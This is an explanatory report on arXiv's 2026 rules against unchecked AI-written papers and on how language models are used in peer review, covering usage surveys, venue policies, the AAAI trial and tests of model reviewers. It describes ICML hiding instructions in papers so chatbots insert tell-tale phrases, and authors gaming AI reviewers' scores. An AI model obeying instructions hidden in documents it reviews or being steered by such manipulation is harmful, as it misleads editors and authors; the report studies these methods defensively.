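In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit text from a model without checking it. The ban requires "incontrovertible" evidence. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include fabricated references and a model's offer to make further changes to a summary. He argued that such text means "we can't trust anything in the paper". A section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

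Dietterich also said that after a ban, authors would need peer-reviewed acceptance before posting on arXiv again. The practice seems milder. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically lifting the restriction after three such papers.

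arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but a fraudulent author may have added someone's name without asking. Sigurðsson described cases in which people with no connection to a large physics collaboration had listed it as an author. arXiv would not suspend the thousands of members of a collaboration for one bad paper. It would leave the collaboration to find the person who submitted it.

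Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers. Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud, raised a different problem in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026), which is that arXiv exists to share papers quickly and freely, and checking their quality isn't part of its stated mission.

arXiv uses detection software and also acts on complaints from readers. Fabricated references are the easiest violation to find this way. At the rate in the *Lancet* audit for early 2026, about 150 of the 42,152 papers that arXiv received in October would contain one. Someone still has to confirm each case, which is a manageable number for a staff but a large addition to the work of volunteers. The rule will catch careless authors more often than weak ones, since a bad paper with real references and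 no leftover chatbot text gives arXiv no grounds for a ban.

### A cap on submissions

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Moderators had previously restricted unusually prolific authors at their discretion. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write independent papers. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

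The cap applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers, as theHigherGeometer notes. Papers that a co-author submits don't count toward it. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time has existed since 2024.

Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the cap as a matter of fairness in a statement quoted by Gault (2026). He said a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, so everyone else's papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complained of papers with very little content and of "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles.

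Submissions rose again in October, the cap's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is usually busier than September, so the rise doesn't show that the cap failed. The total rose by 4 percent between the two months in 2026, compared with about 17 percent in 2024, when it reached around 24,000. One month is too little to tell whether the cap made the difference.

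A cap on the most prolific authors was unlikely to reduce the total much. If 500 people had each been submitting eight papers a month, limiting them to two would remove 3,000 papers, or about 7 percent of the September total. The cap might still save a lot of time if those papers were the hardest to moderate.

### Objections to the cap

The most detailed criticism comes from the biologist Avasthi (2026), who drafted it with Claude's help. Avasthi argues that arXiv blames a small group of authors but restricts everyone, including a lab that finishes three papers after two years' work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so authors may hold back unusual papers that a moderator might turn down.

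The cap is also easy to avoid. Because arXiv counts only the person who submits, five co-authors can post ten papers a month between them, and a paper mill can do the same. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. This makes the cap less harmful to honest teams than Avasthi suggests, but also less effective against organized fraud. It most restricts people who work alone, including many mathematicians and many of the people who generate papers with a chatbot.

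Few researchers working at the old pace submitted more than 24 papers a year, so arXiv's cap of two a month mostly affects them when several papers are ready at once. It is a tighter limit for people who work with agents. Under the cap, one person would need about 30 years to post the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Avasthi thinks the pace of moderation shouldn't decide how quickly science enters the record. Cutts is more sympathetic to arXiv and points out that publishing more papers isn't the same as making progress. Several journals and conferences have adopted similar limits.

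Avasthi and arXiv also disagree about what a preprint is for. Avasthi thinks a single figure with its data, or an analysis that led nowhere, can save another lab months of work, and that AI will produce many more such fragments from legitimate research. arXiv asks for papers that are "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". Polish is now the easiest of these to supply. But small results are useful only if people can find them, which is harder on a server that mixes them with thousands of generated papers.

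Avasthi would replace the cap with software that checks where a paper came from. Authors would attach raw data, code and records of what their AI tools did. Papers with good records would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. These records would expose papers with no research behind them but would be less effective at catching automated research. The AI Scientist writes and runs real code, so even its most trivial paper could come with a full set of files.

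Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible software checks, but that testing them and building them into arXiv's system takes a lot of effort. The checks soon go out of date, because the models change and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does.

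## Can models do the peer reviewing?

Reviewers at machine-learning conferences already use models heavily, often against the rules, and one conference has officially provided a model-written review of every paper. These reviews can be good at finding technical problems and suggesting improvements. Models are less reliable at deciding which papers to accept, and the verdict depends a lot on which model is used.

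### How many reviews involve a model

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially changed 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the review text at several computer science conferences. The share has grown since then. Pangram, which makes the detector of the same name, examined about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, most of them from late 2025. It classed 21 percent as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

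The most detailed data come from ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, which received 24,661 submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two sets of rules for reviewers. Some reviewers couldn't use a model at all. Others could use one to understand the paper and polish their own text, but couldn't ask it to judge the paper or draft the review.

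The team ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram. It classed 52 percent of reviews for papers under the ban as human-written, and 37 percent of reviews for papers under the looser rule. It classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed. When the two groups are weighted by their number of papers, roughly 57 percent of the conference's reviews contained some AI text.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, only 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, less than half the share that Pangram's results suggest. Some reviewers probably didn't want to admit it, and the survey left out those the organizers had caught. But detectors often flag text that a person wrote and a model polished, and the ban allowed grammar checkers that contain a model. The true share is probably between the two figures.

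ICML also hid instructions in each paper under the ban, so that a chatbot given the file would put two particular phrases into its review. This caught about 1.5 percent of roughly 53,000 reviews, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose authors had broken the rule as reviewers. The method missed anyone who asked a chatbot about the paper without uploading it, or who rewrote the answer.

The choice of rule hardly affected the results. ICML randomly moved a tenth of the papers whose authors accepted either rule to the ban. It accepted 27.0 percent of these and 26.5 percent of the others, and the average scores were almost identical. This doesn't show that using a model makes no difference, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a rule, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews only from 35 to 48 percent.

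### What conferences and journals permit

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected the reviewing rules of 111 leading venues in May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| AI partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Official AI reviews | 1 | 1 |

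Medical journals are stricter, which Fichtl and colleagues link to medicine's more developed rules on publication ethics, particularly the ICMJE's recommendations. Of the 18 that partly allow AI, 15 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript, which may contain unpublished results.

Conferences differ on whether and how reviewers may use models. According to Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2026 banned them, while NeurIPS 2025 let reviewers use them to understand concepts. The reviewing system for ACL conferences permits tools that help check proofs. ICLR 2026 didn't forbid particular uses, but reviewers had to disclose even cosmetic uses.

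Several venues are now testing official tools. NeurIPS 2026 is randomly assigning volunteers to review with or without a model, and TMLR, a machine-learning journal, is introducing a model to check whether papers are sound.

### The AAAI trial

AAAI ran the first large official trial in autumn 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. The system produced them in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

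The system reviewed each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into a draft, criticized the draft and revised it. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), people made all the decisions, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content.

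AAAI then asked authors and committee members to rate reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better than the human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But they overemphasized minor issues more often and contained more technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

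The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score can't get a paper rejected. The committee members' answers are more informative. About 47 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their evaluation.

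### Accepting and rejecting papers

The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer does decide whether to accept or reject papers. Yamada and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which its model couldn't have seen in training. It got a balanced accuracy of 0.66, the same as the human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

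The Automated Reviewer and a second human committee had the same average error rate across accepted and rejected papers, but they tended to make opposite mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the committee. It rejected 17 percent of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 52 percent for the committee.

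Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and accepts 32, which was ICLR's rate in 2025. A second round of judging would look roughly like this:

| | Accepts from the 32 accepted papers | Accepts from the 68 rejected papers | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| Second human committee | 15 | 12 | 27 |

The Automated Reviewer would almost double the size of the conference, and more than half of the papers it accepted would be ones people had rejected. The human committee would keep the conference about the same size but replace half of the accepted papers. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different conference and year, and because the committees knew roughly how many papers they could accept.

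A conference could solve the problem of numbers by ranking papers and accepting the 32 with the highest scores. This only works if the scores separate good papers from bad ones. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found that this depends on the model. GPT-5 gave higher scores than human reviewers, averaging 6.8 to their 4.3, but it ranked the papers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.62). Llama 4 gave nearly every paper an 8, and its scores had no relation to the human scores.

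*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers submitted to ACL in 2017. Four models accepted nearly all of them. GPT-5 and o3 accepted about two-thirds, which Verma compares with the conference's real acceptance rate of under 25 percent. That comparison may be unfair, because a public collection called PeerRead also contains 137 papers from this conference, and 88 of them (64 percent) had been accepted. If Verma used this collection, GPT-5 and o3 accepted about the right number.

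Other models are too harsh. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76 percent of the 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5 percent of the articles and another for all 200. A reviewer that objects to every article doesn't help an editor choose among them, even though some surely have real flaws.

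### Finding errors

Planted errors provide a clearer test, since the experimenter knows the right answer. Hamroun added one flaw in the methods or statistics to each article, and the models found between 17 and 60.5 percent of these flaws. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published AAAI papers. Their five-stage system found 64 percent, compared with 43 percent when the task was done in a single request. The system did best on errors of correctness (76 percent) and worst on errors of significance (45 percent), such as edits that misrepresented how a paper related to earlier work. The stage devoted to significance found 53 percent of those errors, but the final review left some of them out.

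These rates sound low, but people often miss planted errors too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. However, a model may find an error planted by another model more easily than one that an author made and believed.

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, the economist Toda (2026) asked several models whether the key results of four published theory papers were right. Toda had helped to identify or correct the mistakes in all four.

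The hardest case was a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. The paper has over 2,000 citations, and its error went uncorrected in print until May 2026. Every model at first endorsed the result, or at least its core logic. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro recognized the gap once Toda pointed to the doubtful step, and after a few more requests it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Claude Opus 4.8 also acknowledged the gap but couldn't construct a valid counterexample.

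The models did better on a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. Its proof assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some minimum size. The sequence sin(log(t + 1)) is a counterexample, since it swings between −1 and 1 forever in smaller and smaller steps. In its first answer, ChatGPT Pro gave this counterexample and a correct proof of the original result. Toda considers that proof more elegant than the published correction, but the correction dates from 2023, so the model may have learned about the error in training.

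Toda also told the models which result to check. A referee has to work out which of a paper's many steps might be wrong, and the Tirole case suggests this is the harder part. Models have become much better at mathematics since May 2026, so newer ones might find the error themselves. Toda already thinks a competent economist with a leading model can do better than current refereeing.

### Advice to authors

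The strongest evidence for model reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), the Harvard study in which former journal editors mostly preferred a model's reviews to human ones. The human reviews came from a service that pays experts to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Researchers had received 134 of these reviews on 124 drafts, and most of those who answered a survey rated the reviews highly.

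Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. In one version of the test, it had only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared unlabeled pairs of human and AI reviews and ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100 percent of them, depending on the area. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources.

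Model judges may favor text by other models, so the editors' verdicts matter. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for this bias. Some of the drafts date from 2019, so Claude may also have had the advantage of seeing the published versions, with their weaknesses already fixed. King and Worthington tested for this too.

The study measured whether one review was better than another, but not whether authors improved their papers by following the reviews. Reviewers were instructed to write comprehensive, constructive comments and not to judge whether a paper suited a particular journal. Models are especially good at being comprehensive. In the ICLR test by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 words per review, compared with about 450 for people. It raised far more of the human reviewers' concerns than a typical single reviewer did, but most of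 that lead disappeared when each review was allowed the same number of points.

Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two cardiology editors rated model reviews higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) thinks the Harvard study's methodology is flawed and that the study raises a more basic question about what science is for.

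### Sameness, prestige and manipulation

Journals ask several reviewers because one may notice what another misses. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30 percent chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will spot it about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). If all three are copies of a model with the same blind spot, the chance stays close to 30 percent.

Models' reviews seem to vary less than people's. Fichtl and colleagues scored how general or specific each ICLR review was, and the scores for GPT-5's reviews had about a third of the spread of those for human reviews. Respondents at AAAI also rated the AI reviews as more uniform in thoroughness. Uniformity protects authors from very bad reviews, but if many journals used the same model, an unusual paper that it rated poorly would get the same verdict at all of them.

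Models can also favor famous authors. In an experiment with 330 economics papers, three of four models, all now old, rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a top male economist or an elite university than when it was anonymous. Human reviewers do this too. In a 2022 experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, 23 percent of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when they saw only its Nobel-winning author's name, and 65 percent did when they saw only his little-known co-author's name.

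Authors can mislead reviewing models more easily than people. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that authors can raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the science. This is a much greater problem when a model's score decides the outcome than when its comments go to the author.

### Guessing who wrote an anonymous paper

Many conferences hide authors' names to reduce bias, but a model may be able to guess them. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract, along with five possible authors who all worked on related topics. The papers had appeared after the models were trained. The open model Qwen2.5-72B picked the right author 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for 20 graduate researchers.

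Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, so the human result is oddly low and makes the model look better than it should. The model also had much more trouble when the other four candidates were colleagues with very similar research interests. With one such set, its shortlist averaged 2.8 of the five names and included the true author 51 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for a random shortlist of that size.

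The study still shows that an abstract can be enough to identify its author when the candidates differ a little more. A real reviewer has no list of five names, but newer models can search the web, where many authors have already posted their papers as preprints. Removing the names from a manuscript may therefore not prevent a model from favoring famous authors, although nobody seems to have tested whether models guess the author while reviewing.

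### Models as a first check

A model can review a paper before any person does, either to help the authors improve it or to help an editor decide which papers need a closer look. ICML tried giving authors this help in January 2026. A Google tool gave them feedback on about 4,500 papers before the deadline, taking around 30 minutes for each, and ICML did not show its reviewers the comments.

There is good evidence for authors using models to review their own papers. Authors can ignore a mistaken comment, and they know the paper well enough to see which of 30 comments matter. A lenient verdict also does little harm when nobody acts on it. Scalene (2026), a newsletter on AI and peer review, discussed comparisons of human and AI reviews, including *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), for which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*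 and related journals. The newsletter concluded that AI was getting closer to replacing human reviewers but was still some way off, and that authors might be the best people to use the tools for now.

Rejecting papers automatically is riskier. In the example with 100 submissions, the Automated Reviewer would reject 38 papers, including 5 of the 32 that the conference had accepted. Using it as a filter would cut the human reviewers' work by more than a third. An overloaded conference may find this worthwhile, especially since a second human committee would have rejected 17 of the 32. But authors would soon learn to write for the filter, so someone should at least glance at each paper before rejecting it.

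### Models as one reviewer among several

AAAI's trial is the best argument for adding a model's review to the human ones. The AI and the human reviewers each found problems that the other had missed, and the extra review cost less than a dollar. The AI also gave no score, which limited its influence on the decision.

Respondents complained, though, that long reviews take time to read. At 15 minutes each, reading 22,977 AI reviews would take committee members about 5,700 hours. A conference could ask the model for only its three most serious objections, but models are weakest at judging what matters most.

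The argument also assumes that the human reviews are independent of the model's. If more than half of them already contain AI text, as at ICML, a paper with three human reviews and one AI review may have fewer than four independent opinions. An official, labeled AI review might reduce this problem if reviewers no longer felt the need to ask a chatbot themselves. In the ICML survey, 54 percent of respondents supported some kind of trial of fully automated reviews alongside human ones, and 30 percent opposed it.

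### Models as a replacement

The case for replacing human reviewers starts with the poor state of the present system. Human committees disagree about half of the papers they accept, and authors can wait months for a reply. Turner (2026) mentions in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that a paper Turner coauthored on using AI to relieve overloaded reviewers had been in peer review for over six months. If models also write better comments than paid experts, journals may have little reason to keep waiting for unpaid ones.

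The Harvard results make this a serious argument for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve their papers. They are much weaker evidence about choosing papers, which the human reviewers in that study weren't asked to do. Turner also separates the two tasks, and thinks that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts. The tests of accept and reject decisions support this. Some models would accept nearly everything and others would send nearly everything back, so a journal's choice of model would largely determine what it published.

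Better models may fix this, and GPT-5 already ranked papers much more sensibly than the open models did. Manipulation may be harder to fix, because authors could test a paper on the same model as often as they liked before submitting it, which they can't do with a human referee.

Reviewing also trains the people who do it. Some ICML reviewers said they review partly to learn about a subfield, and some AAAI respondents feared that relying on AI would erode reviewing skills. Journals that gave up human reviewers would eventually have fewer people able to tell when a model was wrong.
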